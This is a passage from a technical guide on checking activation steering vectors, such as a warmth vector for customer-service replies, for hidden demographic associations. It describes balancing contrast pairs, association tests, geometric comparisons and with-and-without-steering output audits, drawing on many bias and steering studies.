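where n is the number of texts containing the word and p is the share of those texts that are in the positive half. If "mother" occurs in 100 texts and 64 of them are warm, z = 0.14/0.05 = 2.8, which is unlikely to be chance. About one word in 20 will fall outside the range from −2 to 2 by chance alone, so a search through 1,000 words will raise around 50 false alarms. A list of demographic words drawn up in advance keeps the number manageable.

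*Competency Problems* describes classifiers trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When the input was a single word, words strongly tied to a label in the training data shifted the predicted probability by more than 10 percentage points for some labels.

One cue can also imply another. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when prompts gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a man's name, it made him an engineer in 95.2% of its answers. If the model also infers gender from occupation, deleting the names from a set of examples about engineers and social workers will not remove gender from it. Dialect needs to be counted too, since Cyberey and colleagues built their race vectors from texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English. They chose that contrast deliberately, but a set of warm and cold replies could introduce some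 of it by accident if the cold replies are more formal.

After finishing the counts, the developer can swap groups within pairs. For example, if a pair contains a warm and a cold reply to a complaint from Emily, the developer keeps it and adds a copy that changes Emily to James, along with any pronouns, in both replies. The warm and cold halves now each mention Emily as often as James, so the explicit name cue cancels.

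Assigning names at random is less reliable. With 100 separate texts in each half and an even chance of either gender, the shares of female names in the two halves will differ by up to 14 percentage points in 95% of sets. Chance alone can therefore produce nearly half the imbalance in the worked example.

A language model can rewrite each text for the other group, but it may change more than the group. *SCOPE* (2026) uses a similar method to create fairness tests. It reduces each stereotype to a topic and two groups, such as emotional sensitivity with gay men and straight men, and GPT-4o mini then writes ten prompts for each group. The prompts in a pair are supposed to differ only in the group. *Once Upon a Bias* (2026) finds other differences in 62,873 bedtime stories that 16 models wrote in response to matching requests for a son or a daughter. The stories for sons put more emphasis on agency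 (acting and achieving) and less on communion (caring and relating to others).

For a warmth vector, that would put the confound back into the examples. Replacing the words directly is safer, but someone has to read the results, because "her" can become "his" or "him" and some sentences make no sense after the swap. Names can also suggest age or class, so each group needs several names.

Swapping produces warm and cold replies to women and warm and cold replies to men, so the developer can compute a separate vector from each group's replies. If activations are simple sums, as in the worked example, the two vectors will differ only by noise. If they differ by more than that, the model represents warmth differently depending on the group, and the combined vector is a compromise that may work better for one group. In that case, the developer has reason to check carefully for a gap change later.

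Even perfectly balanced contrast pairs do not ensure that a vector works equally well on every input. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) used multiple-choice questions from 40 datasets as contrast pairs and randomized whether the target answer was A or B and, where it applied, Yes or No. The vectors still often worked better when the target answer had a particular letter or was "Yes", and which letter worked better varied by dataset.

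For several behaviors, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs. Tan and colleagues note that balancing the data couldn't fix the dependence on letters and words, because they had already balanced it. Similarly, a warmth vector built from pairs with perfectly swapped customer names might still make replies to James warmer than replies to Emily.

### Testing what the audit missed

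Xenos and colleagues point out that hidden imbalances can remain after explicit balancing. A classifier can look for combinations of cues that a word-by-word audit would miss. The developer trains it to predict from the demographic cues in each text whether the text came from the warm half or the cold half. If the cues don't help predict the half, the classifier should be right about 50% of the time on pairs it has not seen in training.

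The classifier's inputs should be features the developer has not swapped, such as occupations, hobbies, places, dialect markers and topics. With the full text, it could succeed just by detecting warmth. The swapped names and pronouns alone would not help, since they now match by construction. Both members of a pair, and their swapped copies, must stay together in either the training set or the test set, or the classifier may partly memorize the pairs.

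With 200 test texts, chance alone will produce accuracies from about 43% to 57%, so a result of 52% doesn't prove the halves match. A subtle difference could still add up over hundreds of pairs. A result of 65% means something is wrong, and the cues the classifier weights most heavily will often show what it is.

### Examples written by people and by models

Developers often have a language model write the examples. Tan and colleagues drew their datasets mostly from a model-written collection with 1,000 items per category. This takes little work, but asking a model for examples of a behavior can also change what kinds of people it writes about.

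In *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025) asked five models for simple children's stories, sometimes adding a trait that psychologists link to a gender stereotype. They counted gendered words and subtracted the female share from the male share. With no trait in the prompt, the gap for GPT-4o was 0.432. Traits stereotyped as feminine, such as empathy, lowered it by 0.206 on average, and traits stereotyped as masculine, such as assertiveness, raised it by 0.097.

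These figures give a rough idea of how much imbalance a developer might introduce. A gap of 0.226 means that 39% of the gendered words are female, and a gap of 0.529 means 24%. If GPT-4o wrote the positive half from feminine-coded traits and the negative half from masculine-coded ones, the female share would differ by about 15 percentage points between the halves, even if the prompts never mentioned gender. The worked example assumed a difference of 30 points. The smallest of the five models didn't shift toward women when given feminine-coded traits, so the imbalance depends on which model writes the examples.

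Personality can have a much larger effect. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave models 826 completed personality questionnaires and asked them to invent the person behind each. They then changed the answers to maximize psychoticism, a scale that covers traits such as hostility and disregard for convention. The share of non-binary people among those GPT-4o invented rose from 29% to 89%, while for GPT-3.5 it stayed below 1%. If a developer used GPT-4o to write characters for a vector against hostility, the vector could also separate non-binary people from everyone else.

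Newer models still have this problem. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne et al., 2026) collected about 650,000 stories in 10 languages from 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Each prompt fixed one attribute of the main character, and the researchers recorded which other attributes the model filled in. Every model produced between 20 and 45 associations that British raters considered harmful. All 23 disproportionately gave non-binary characters jobs in the arts and creative industries. Claude Opus scores 99.7% on BBQ, so a high score on that benchmark does not guarantee that a model will write balanced examples.

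In the same study, telling models to avoid stereotypes reduced the number of harmful associations, but asking for diverse and inclusive characters worked no better than giving no instruction. Asking the model to check its own examples is less promising. The models' ratings of harm agreed moderately with people's, but the models underrated stereotypes about religion, age, education and income. The developer should still audit the finished texts, whichever prompt was used.

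People have stereotypes too, and a small set written by one person may repeat that person's habits in every pair. It probably helps to have several people write the examples, each writing both halves of a pair so that their habits appear in both. Demographic cues are easiest to swap in hand-written templates, but the templates may not resemble the conversations in which the vector will be used.

*AmbiSteer* (2026), which steers models that handle both images and text, involves a similar choice. Open-ended answers are closer to real use but may also differ in length and wording. The paper builds vectors from both these answers and a cleaner contrast, because it is unclear whether realism or a clean contrast matters more. For demographic cues, a reasonable compromise is to use realistic replies but control their names, occupations and topics.

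### Which tokens the activations come from

The same texts can produce different vectors depending on where the developer reads the activations. A study from July 2026, Ye, Ran and colleagues' *Where Steering Signals Come From*, compared the options on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. To make a model use emojis, for example, the source text could be an instruction and a question, the same prompt followed by an answer full of emojis, or only the answer. The researchers read either the last token or the average over all tokens, and kept the steering procedure the same. An automatic judge counted a reply as a success if it showed the target behavior and was still readable. The average success rates were:

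| Source text | Last token | Average of all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Prompt and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

The best vectors came from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Ye and colleagues argue that the useful signal is in what the model is about to do, not in text that already shows the behavior. Each figure uses the best layers and strength they found, so a developer who had to choose these in advance would probably get worse results.

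That study did not look at demographic associations, but it has a practical implication for them. If the developer reads activations only from the prompt, names, pronouns and family anecdotes in the answers can't enter the vector, because the model hasn't processed any answers yet. Cues in the instruction still can, so "Reply like a caring mother" is a bad way to ask for warmth. The model's own demographic associations with warmth may also be present in those activations, so the choice of token can reduce imbalance but will not remove overlap.

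The researchers improved the results further with a method they call tail subtraction. They recorded the activation at the last token of a prompt containing an instruction, some demonstrations, a question and the first few words of a reply, then subtracted the activation for the same question and opening words alone. Averaging these differences gave Gemma a success rate of 0.863, compared with 0.601 when they subtracted negative examples the ordinary way. A customer's name in the question should mostly cancel because it appears in both prompts, but the instruction and demonstrations appear only in the first, so they need the most careful audit for names.

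### Recomputing the vector

A developer cannot tell from a single vector how much it depends on the particular examples used to build it. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) measures this by building vectors from five different subsets of 24 examples and calculating the standard deviation of the improvement. A developer can do the same for side effects by drawing random subsets of pairs, recomputing the vector each time and recording its component along d. Each pair should stay with its swapped copy, because separating them would bring back the imbalance that swapping removed. If the component averages 0.2 and ranges from 0.18 to 0.22, it is probably not caused by a few unusual pairs, but if it ranges from −0.1 to 0.5, the developer needs more examples before drawing a conclusion.

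Resampling can't reveal a flaw shared by the whole set of examples. If one model wrote every example and made most of the warm characters women, the random subsets will tend to have the same bias. The developer should also rebuild the vector from new versions of the examples, with different writers, topics and prompt formats.

These versions can be useful even if they point in different directions. Braun tried seven types of prompt on 36 datasets and found that the resulting vectors had distinct directions but steered about equally well. A developer may therefore have several effective warmth vectors to choose from, some with less of an association than others. If the association is strong in one version and nearly absent in another, the examples are probably responsible, and the developer can use the set with the weaker association. If it appears in every version, the model is more likely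 to be the cause, and further work on the examples will probably not remove it.

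## Examine the vector itself with association tests and geometry

A developer who recomputes a warmth vector and tracks its component along a demographic direction needs a way to find that direction and to judge whether a component of 0.2 is large. Researchers faced similar problems before steering, when they looked for stereotypes in word embeddings. A word embedding is a fixed list of numbers that represents a word, and words that appear in similar contexts have similar lists.

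### From word lists to a steering vector

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) adapts a psychology experiment to word embeddings. In the experiment, people pair two concepts faster if they associate them with each other. The adaptation, the Word Embedding Association Test, uses cosine similarities instead of reaction times.

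The test needs two sets of target words, such as European American and African American names, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. Each target word w gets a score:

s(w) = mean cos(w, words in A) − mean cos(w, words in B)

The effect size is the average score of the first set of targets minus the average score of the second, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores. It can't exceed 2. In embeddings built from 840 billion tokens of web text, European American names were closer to the pleasant words than African American names were, with an effect size of 1.41.

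A steering vector is a single item, so a second formula from the same paper suits it better. This one scores a word on its own:

score(w) = [mean cos(w, A) − mean cos(w, B)] / standard deviation of cos(w, x) over every x in A and B

Caliskan and colleagues used an association test to measure how close 50 occupations were to female and male words. The scores correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in those occupations in the United States.

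To adapt the formula, the developer replaces w with the steering vector v. A becomes the activations for texts about one group and B those for texts about another, all from the layer where the vector will act. The developer has no labor statistics to compare the score with, but can still use the permutation test from the main method, which measures how often randomly assigned group labels would produce a difference as large as the real one.

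Suppose a developer has four texts about women and four about men, and the warmth vector has these cosine similarities with their activations:

| Texts about | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.095 |
| Men | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.020 |

The averages differ by 0.075 and the standard deviation of all eight numbers is 0.050, so the effect size is 1.5. There are 70 ways to divide eight numbers into two labeled groups of four. Only two, the real division and the one that swaps 0.04 and 0.06 between the groups, put the women's average at least 0.075 above the men's. The p-value is therefore 2/70, or 0.029. This p-value is correct only if the developer predicted beforehand that the vector would lean toward women. Otherwise, equally large differences in the other direction also count, and the p-value doubles to 0.057.

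A real test needs more than eight texts. If every text about a woman has a swapped copy about a man, the developer should shuffle labels only within pairs, because shuffling across pairs mixes in differences of topic. A developer who tests many groups should also correct for multiple comparisons, because ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

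Effect sizes are easy to misread. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) warns that a large one isn't necessarily statistically significant. It can also be trivial in practice. Dividing all eight cosines by 100 would leave the effect size and the p-value exactly as they were, although the vector would now barely lean toward either group. So the developer should also work out how far steering moves an activation from one group toward the other:

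share of the gap = α(v·d) / (d·d)

Here d is the average activation for texts about women minus the average for texts about men. In the earlier example of unbalanced warm and cold texts, v was b + 0.3d. If b is perpendicular to d, steering at strength 1 moves every activation along d by 30% of the distance between the two averages. A shift of that size is worth investigating, but a shift of 0.3% probably isn't, even if the p-value is tiny.

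### The result depends on the texts

May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, extended the test from words to sentences. They put each word into sentences that add as little meaning as possible, such as "This is Katie.", then compared the vectors that several models produced for those sentences. This is closer to what a developer does with a steering vector, since an activation also depends on the surrounding text.

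Their results show how fragile the test can be. Three of their tests used different lists to measure the same racial association between names and pleasant or unpleasant words. For sentences run through ELMo, an early language model, the p-values were 1, 0.97 and 0.0001. The p-value of 1 came from the longest lists, which should have given the clearest result. With BERT, another early model, the test for associating math with men and the arts with women had a p-value of 0.00001. Replacing math with science raised it to 0.14.

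May and colleagues suspect that the templates may be less neutral than they look, or that cosine similarity doesn't suit these models. They conclude that the test can detect bias but can't show that it's absent. Even a positive result may not hold for other words for the same group.

In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (2016), an earlier draft of the word-embedding study, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan took every word list from published psychology experiments, which kept them from choosing lists that happened to work. They also noted that their p-values reflect variation among words, not among people. Similarly, a p-value for a steering vector reflects variation among the developer's texts, and a different writer might have produced quite different texts.

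No standard list of texts exists for checking a customer-service vector, so the developer will have to write one. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) points out that the lists in word embedding bias studies are usually small and that many studies include no neutral words for comparison. *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings* (2019) discusses whether a score is significant given the other lists that someone could have used.

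It helps to write several sets of texts for each group and report the score for every set. One set could use first names, another words such as "woman" and "man", and a third first-person remarks that reveal the speaker's group. May and colleagues found significant associations more often with names than with group terms, so a developer who tries only one kind may get a misleading result. A set of texts that mention no group is also useful. If these also average 0.02 in the example above, texts about men score like neutral ones, and the vector is associated with texts about women.

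### Centering and comparison vectors

Activations from the same layer tend to share a large component, whatever the text is about. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Jagdish Tripathy and Marcus Buckmann compared mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typically Black or White. The paired activations had a cosine similarity close to 1 at nearly every layer.

The common component can make the cosines differ between groups even when v doesn't separate them. Suppose every activation extends 10 units in the direction of v, but the activations have length 50 for group A and 52 for group B. The cosines are then 0.200 and 0.192, and if they vary little within each group, the effect size will be very large. The developer can fix this by centering, which means subtracting the average activation from every activation before computing the cosines. In this example,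 the cosines are then 0 for both groups.

The average should weight the two groups equally, so that having more texts about one of them doesn't shift the center. Cyberey and colleagues instead center on neutral prompts, meaning ones that the model doesn't strongly associate with either group. The advantage is that zero then means something close to "no group", provided the prompts really are neutral.

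Next, the developer needs to know what cosines are normal for a steering vector. Random directions set too low a baseline because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Vectors built from real texts and demographic directions both tend to lie in the directions where texts vary, so their cosines can be larger than chance would predict. In 4,096 dimensions, 95% of random directions have a cosine between about −0.03 and 0.03 with any given direction. A cosine of 0.1 is far outside that range but could still be normal for a steering vector.

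Vectors for unrelated behaviors make a better comparison. The developer might build 20 of them with the same procedure, for behaviors such as using bullet points or giving examples. If their cosines with the gender direction range from −0.15 to 0.15, a cosine of 0.1 for the warmth vector is unremarkable, but 0.4 is well outside the range.

The developer can also flip a coin for each contrast pair to decide which text counts as positive, recompute the vector, and repeat this 1,000 times. The spread of v·d across the shuffled vectors shows how large a demographic component these pairs would produce by chance. The raw component is a better measure here than the cosine because shuffling cancels the warmth, leaving shorter vectors whose cosines can be inflated.

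### Where a demographic direction comes from

The simplest way to obtain d is to subtract averages, as in the formula above. If all the activations have roughly the same length r, the difference in mean cosines equals (v·d)/(r|v|), where |v| is the length of v. The association test and a direct comparison of v with d therefore measure nearly the same thing, except that the test also depends on how consistent the difference is across texts.

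Choosing which texts should represent a group is the hard part. Cyberey and colleagues built two race vectors for each of four models, one of which was the dialect-based vector mentioned earlier. The other came from texts by people who wrote once from the perspective of their own racial identity and once from that of another.

They tried both vectors on a simulated trial in which the only evidence is something the defendant said, and the model has to convict or acquit. They also changed the prompt, either by switching the defendant's dialect or by stating the defendant's race. In this table, positive numbers mean more convictions for Black defendants or when steering toward the Black end:

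| Model | Cosine between the race vectors | Dialect in prompt | Race stated in prompt | Steering, dialect vector | Steering, identity vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | −1.4 | −14.4 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.70 | −1.9 | −6.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.68 | −0.3 | −7.8 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| Saul-7B | 0.58 | 2.9 | −14.7 | 19.7 | 4.6 |

In the first three models, the two vectors were far from identical but gave similar results. Changes to the prompt were much less consistent. Stating the defendant's race lowered convictions of Black defendants in all four models, while steering toward the Black end raised convictions. A developer who tested only with stated race would therefore have expected steering to have the opposite effect. Perhaps chat training makes models cautious when a prompt mentions race openly.

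Saul-7B, a model trained on legal documents, had the most striking result. Switching the dialect in the prompt produced a gap of about 2.5 points (2.9 in the paper's detailed results), whereas steering with the dialect vector gave a sensitivity of about 20. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because the first is a difference between two sets of real sentences and the second is the change in conviction rate per unit of steering strength. The steering scale is meant to run from −1 to 1 across the range of group signals in the validation texts, and ordinary sentences may lie much closer to the middle. The result therefore shows that Saul-7B's verdicts depend heavily on something in the vector, but not that the model convicts Black defendants 20 points more often.

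An association with a dialect vector may not reflect race, because the vector can also contain informality or whatever the model associates with education and class. Cyberey and colleagues include such indirect cues on purpose, because a model can discriminate through them without any mention of race. They also noticed that the model linked many sentences to a different group from the one in the dataset's label. Their method gives more weight to sentences that the model associates strongly with a group, so the vector reflects the model's idea of the group more than the group's actual characteristics.

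The gender vector comes from sentences that ChatGPT wrote to reflect common gender stereotypes and traits. This is a reasonable choice for an audit, but it makes overlap with a behavior vector harder to interpret. Some of the sentences probably describe women as warm, so a warmth vector would overlap with the gender vector almost by definition.

The large gap between Saul-7B's two steering results adds to the doubt. The two vectors came from different layers and had different scales, which may explain part of the gap. The difference in layers also makes their cosine similarity of 0.58 hard to interpret, since a direction may not have the same meaning at both layers.

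Cyberey and colleagues ran two tests of whether steering reflects real risks, mainly using gender in credit scoring. In the first, they added first names to loan applications that didn't otherwise mention gender. The more often parents give a name to girls, the further it lay toward the female end of the gender vector, with correlations from 0.70 to 0.82. When an application stated the gender, Llama 3.1's predictions of bad credit differed by only 0.7 points between women and men, compared with a steering sensitivity of 5.1. With names given only to girls or only to boys, the gap was 4.3 points.

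In all four models, the gap by name went in the same direction as the steering result, which is good evidence that the steering result reflects something real. The size of the effect is less certain, because Llama's gap fell to 1.3 points once the researchers included names for which up to 10% of bearers are of the other sex.

The second test measured how much of the variation in predictions came from each financial variable, such as credit history. Steering gender changed these shares by at most 0.01, while adding names changed them by up to 0.07, so the gender vector mostly preserved the influence of the financial variables. But neither test separates race from dialect in the simulated trial, so the objection to the largest result still applies.

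A developer should build at least two directions for each demographic attribute, using different kinds of text. One could come from swapped names and pronouns, which carry fewer stereotypes, and the other from longer texts in which people describe themselves. Each direction should also separate texts or names that weren't used to build it. Checking a steering vector against only one direction can miss an association. If two race directions have a cosine of 0.70, a steering vector perpendicular to the first can still have a cosine of up to √(1 − 0.70²), or about 0.71, with the second.

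### Equal decisions with unequal activations

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* gives a good reason to look inside a model even when it treats groups equally. In the paper's mortgage experiment, Google's Gemma-3-12B approved 27.27% of 1,500 applications with White names and 27.13% of the same applications with Black names. Only 22 pairs received different decisions, 12 in favor of the White name and 10 in favor of the Black one. Yet the average difference between the paired activations grew from a length of almost 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then shrank to about 8 in the last.

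Steering the 32 approved applications with White names toward the average for Black names, at strength 40 in layers 18 to 24, turned almost all of them into denials. Steering denied applications with Black names toward the average for White names rarely produced an approval. In Qwen2.5-14B, decisions on applications with Black names were the easiest to flip. Llama-3.1-8B gave no reliable result, because steering made it stop favoring the two permitted answers.

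They also added the difference vector from layer 46 at layer 24, where it flipped every approval at strength 10. They conclude that the large difference in the late layers still contains information relevant to the decision. But the vector from layer 46 is much longer than the one from layer 24, so a lower strength doesn't mean a smaller change to the activations.

Length also complicates their placebo test. They computed placebo vectors from pairs in which both names were White or both were Black, and these flipped far fewer decisions than the racial vector. But the placebo vectors were also shorter, and the paper reports no test with placebo vectors as long as the racial one. The model had denied about two thirds of the sample to begin with, so a large enough push in any direction might cause denials. A random vector of equal length would have been a useful control.

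Two further experiments suggest that the equal treatment was fragile. Training 5,888 of the model's 12 billion parameters to deny applicants with Black names created a large gap. In the other experiment, a second model searched for instructions that would have the same effect without asking for racial bias. The most damaging instructions it found led to approval rates of 37.6% for White names and 10.0% for Black names, although another of the four searches produced a gap of less than 2 percentage points.

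These were deliberate attempts to create bias, unlike a warmth vector. They are still relevant because later layers seem to keep the decisions equal by ignoring a difference present in earlier ones, and a steering vector changes what those later layers receive. Equal treatment without the vector is therefore weak evidence of equal treatment with it.

### Reading a vector through output words or learned features

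A demographic direction can reveal an association only with the group it represents. Two other methods can find associations that the developer didn't think to look for.

One method is to find the output words that the vector promotes. At the end of the model, every token in the vocabulary has a list of numbers, u, and the token's score is roughly u·h, where h is the final activation. Adding αv to h would change that score by α(u·v), so the developer can compute u·v for every token and read the top and bottom of the ranking. If a warmth vector promotes "glad", "dear" and "mom", then "mom" is worth investigating. The developer can also subtract the result for "he" from the result for "she", which gives the term w·v from the earlier formula for a default shift.

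This method skips every layer between the one where the vector acts and the output. In Gemma, the last layer shrank the racial difference from about 1,200 to 8, so a calculation that leaves out the later layers can be badly wrong. The method is also poor at finding associations that don't depend on single words. Many names consist of several tokens, and a tone that suits one culture better than another may not involve any particular word. The ranking takes little compute and can suggest associations to test, but an unremarkable ranking doesn't show that the vector has none.

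The other method is to break the vector down into the features of a sparse autoencoder. This has a technical difficulty. The autoencoder learns from whole activations, and in the usual design each feature is either absent or present in a positive amount. A steering vector is a difference between activations, so it may need a negative amount of a feature that was more active in the cold examples. It is safer to run the warm and cold texts through the autoencoder separately, average each feature over each half, and subtract. The developer then reads the texts that most strongly activate the features with the largest differences. (Some methods go on to edit the vector feature by feature.)

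Tripathy and Buckmann tried a similar analysis on their mortgage applications, using autoencoders with about 16,000 features at four layers of Gemma. They looked for features that differed between Black and White names after accounting for the financial details. The features with the largest differences had no recognizable connection to race, even though the racial direction as a whole could flip decisions. They suggest that race may be spread over many features, or that their autoencoders were too small to isolate it. Either way, not finding a race feature in a steering vector doesn't rule out a racial association.

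Finding one doesn't settle the matter either, since steering with Anthropic's gender-bias-awareness feature increased age bias as well.

### Whether similarity predicts side effects

All of these methods assume that adding a vector that points toward something will produce more of that thing. Ong and colleagues tested this assumption on a large scale, though not for demographic groups. For each steering vector, they generated replies to 96 prompts at five strengths, with four samples at each strength, and measured a side effect as the slope of a behavior's score against steering strength.

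Similarity between steering vectors predicted these side effects poorly. Ordinary cosine similarity explained 6% of the variation in Gemma-3-4B, 1% in Gemma-3-12B and 19% in Qwen2.5-7B. Whitening, which rescales the activations so they vary about equally in every direction, raised the two Gemma figures to 22% and 23% but didn't help with Qwen. Removing the largest component the steering vectors shared raised the figure for Gemma-3-12B to 23% but cut Qwen's to 3%. Because the best measure differed by model, a developer would have to know the side effects already to choose it.

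Some developers check a vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction and treat a low value as a sign that the vector won't weaken refusals. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between that cosine and the measured effect on refusal in any of the three models they tested. Checking a warmth vector against a gender direction is the same kind of test, so a low cosine with gender may be equally uninformative about the vector's effects.

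They also developed a forecasting method that takes some account of the layers in between. They recorded activations from ordinary, unsteered replies at two layers and fitted a linear map, W, that predicts the later activation from the earlier one. For each behavior, they also trained a linear probe, r, that predicts its score from the later activation. The forecast side effect of a vector is

(Wv)·r

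The forecasts ranked side effects better than cosine similarity did, but the correlation was still weak. When the method had no measured side effects for a behavior, its forecasts had an average rank correlation of 0.27 to 0.39 with the true side effects, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. Among the 10% of side effects that the method forecast to be largest, it correctly predicted whether the behavior would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right in 50% to 58%. Cosine similarity was right in 66% to 75%, and the difference between the two methods could be due to chance. The 10% forecast to be largest also included only about a fifth of the side effects that were actually among the largest.

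Some behaviors change a lot whatever the developer steers, and simply ranking behaviors by their average change identified the largest side effects more accurately than the forecasts did. If demographic outcomes work the same way, it would make sense to test several unrelated vectors to see which bias measures change most easily, then use the largest samples for those measures when testing the warmth vector.

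The 67 behaviors in the study include empathy, consistency of tone and adapting to a stated audience, but no demographic outcomes, such as whom the model writes about by default or how differently it treats two groups. The study is therefore evidence about how far to trust geometry in general, and the 23% figure could be higher or lower for gender or race.

A developer could extend the method to default shifts by training a probe to predict, from unsteered activations, whether a story's nurse will be a woman. The current method could not predict a gap change, because W and r are both linear and so predict the same change for every customer. Fitting a separate map for each group might solve this, but it would need testing.

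### Acting on a good or bad result

If a vector leans clearly toward one group on several sets of texts, and more than unrelated vectors do, the developer has reason to recheck the contrast examples. If the lean remains after the developer balances those examples, the output tests should start with that group. It would be premature to reject the vector at this stage, because the lean may do no harm if it doesn't affect later layers.

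Measuring the component takes almost no effort compared with generating and rating thousands of replies, so a developer with dozens of candidate vectors can screen them this way and test the outputs of only the best few.

A vector that shows no association still needs the full set of output tests, including tests for the groups that looked unaffected, because the association test may have used the wrong texts or later layers may create the association. A developer can claim only that the test detected no association with the chosen texts at the chosen layer. The record should list those texts so that others can try different ones.

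## Compare the model's outputs with and without steering

A vector's geometry can suggest where to look for side effects, but a developer has to examine the model's outputs to learn whether steering changes how the model treats people. In the basic audit, the developer runs the same prompts with and without the vector and compares the outputs. The developer should choose the prompts, steering strengths, controls and statistical tests before seeing results. Otherwise it is too easy to keep the choices that make the vector look good.

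### Prompts that name no group and prompts that differ only in group

To find default shifts, the developer uses prompts that name no group, such as "Write a story about a nurse", and counts whom the model depicts. The prompts should cover many roles, and the developer should look at each role separately. Suppose a warmth vector raises the share of women among nurses from 75% to 90% and lowers it among mechanics from 20% to 5%. The average across both jobs hasn't changed, although both stereotypes have become stronger. (Cultural defaults need additional measures, such as survey questions.)

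To find changes in the gap between groups, the developer needs matched prompts that differ only in group. For example, the same complaint letter might be signed by Emily in one prompt and James in another, with the model answering both with and without steering. Some prompts should state the group and others should only hint at it, since Cyberey and colleagues got very different results when race was stated than when it was suggested by dialect.

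The test prompts also need to cover situations where side effects can appear. Ong and colleagues used six kinds of prompts, including coding problems, creative writing and complaints from angry customers, because a behavior such as empathy rarely appears when a model is asked to fix code. Similarly, a model steered toward warmth may treat demographic groups differently when customers ask for refunds, even if it treats them alike when they ask about opening hours.

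### Multiple choice, stories, advice and decisions

Multiple-choice questions are easy to score, but the results may depend on the format. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built vectors from questions about social norms in which A meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". They then changed which letter went with which meaning and kept the vectors the same. On average across four models, the vectors pushed harder toward the original letters than toward the original meanings in all five new arrangements. In one arrangement, the push was 3.00 toward the letters and −0.33 toward the meanings, so the vectors pushed slightly away from the original meanings. On a different dataset, about everyday actions, the vectors mostly followed the meanings. A developer who uses multiple choice should therefore shuffle which letter goes with which answer.

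Gao and colleagues also rebuilt three of Panickssery and colleagues' vectors for Llama 2 and tested them in both formats. The sycophancy vector lowered the multiple-choice sycophancy score by 0.48 but raised the sycophancy rating of written replies by 1.11. The refusal vector had a large effect on multiple-choice answers and no clear effect on written replies. The two formats use different scales, so only the directions of the effects are comparable. If the formats can give conflicting results for the behavior that a vector targets, they can presumably do so for bias too.

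The audit should therefore include at least one task that resembles the vector's actual use. Stories are good for detecting default shifts. Advice can reveal gap changes, for example if the model suggests asking for a smaller refund when the customer has a certain kind of name. Decisions about people are the easiest to interpret because each has a clear outcome, and *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* counted how many decisions flipped under steering. Refusals and unusable replies need a separate count, because treating them as denials could create a false gap.

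If a language model rates the stories and advice, it should see neither the customer's name nor whether the vector was on, or its own biases may affect the scores. In the study by Ong and colleagues, two automatic judges agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.93. But when one of the researchers rated replies for 15 behaviors without seeing the judge's scores, agreement between the researcher and the judge met the study's standard for only four. Empathy was one of the four, which is mildly reassuring for using an automatic judge to rate warmth.

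### Choosing the steering strengths

The developer should use prompts that aren't in the audit to choose steering strengths that produce the target behavior and keep the text readable. Ong and colleagues looked for the widest range of strengths in which every sampled reply passed two checks. The reply couldn't be too repetitive, and its perplexity, which measures how unexpected the text is to the unsteered model, could rise by at most 20%. They then tested five evenly spaced strengths within that range. An audit should include the strength intended for use, as well as weaker and stronger ones.

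It is also worth checking that the vector does what its name suggests. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) tested vectors meant to reduce sycophancy in two models, scoring each in two ways. All four scores improved on questions where the user was wrong, but three got worse on matching questions where the user was right. This suggests that the vectors partly made the models disagree with users whether or not they were right. If such a vector widened a gap between groups, it would be unclear whether honesty or contrariness caused it.

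### Four conditions

The audit compares four conditions:

- no steering
- the vector
- random vectors of equal length
- a prompt that produces the same change in behavior.

It helps to run the unsteered condition twice. Any "gap change" between the two runs must be noise, so if many of these comparisons come out significant, something is wrong with the statistics. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two samples from the same model in this way.

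Steering with random vectors tests whether any vector of the same size would have a similar effect. In a small check by Ong and colleagues, random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007 on a four-point scale, even at 7.5 times the normal strength. The median significant side effect of a real vector was 0.20 to 0.25, so general disruption probably didn't cause these side effects.

Random vectors had a much larger effect in the experiment by Luo and colleagues. They argue that vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts, so they scaled each vector until it changed the model's next-token probabilities on neutral prompts by about the same amount. Random vectors scaled this way produced, on average, 26.5% of the anti-sycophancy vector's effect. A developer can't assume random vectors will do nothing, and should ideally compare them with the steering vector at equal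 disturbance as well as equal length.

Comparing the steering vector with random vectors is also a fairly weak test. Almost every random direction is nearly perpendicular to the real vector, so this control can't show that the effect is specific to the intended behavior. Luo and colleagues tried a stricter comparison, the coin-flip shuffle of contrast pairs described earlier, but about a quarter of the resulting vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the original. Only four of the 320 shuffled vectors had a larger effect than the original, and all four had a cosine similarity above 0.80. A shuffled vector may therefore have as large an effect as the original simply because it points in much the same direction. Vectors for unrelated behaviors are also useful controls.

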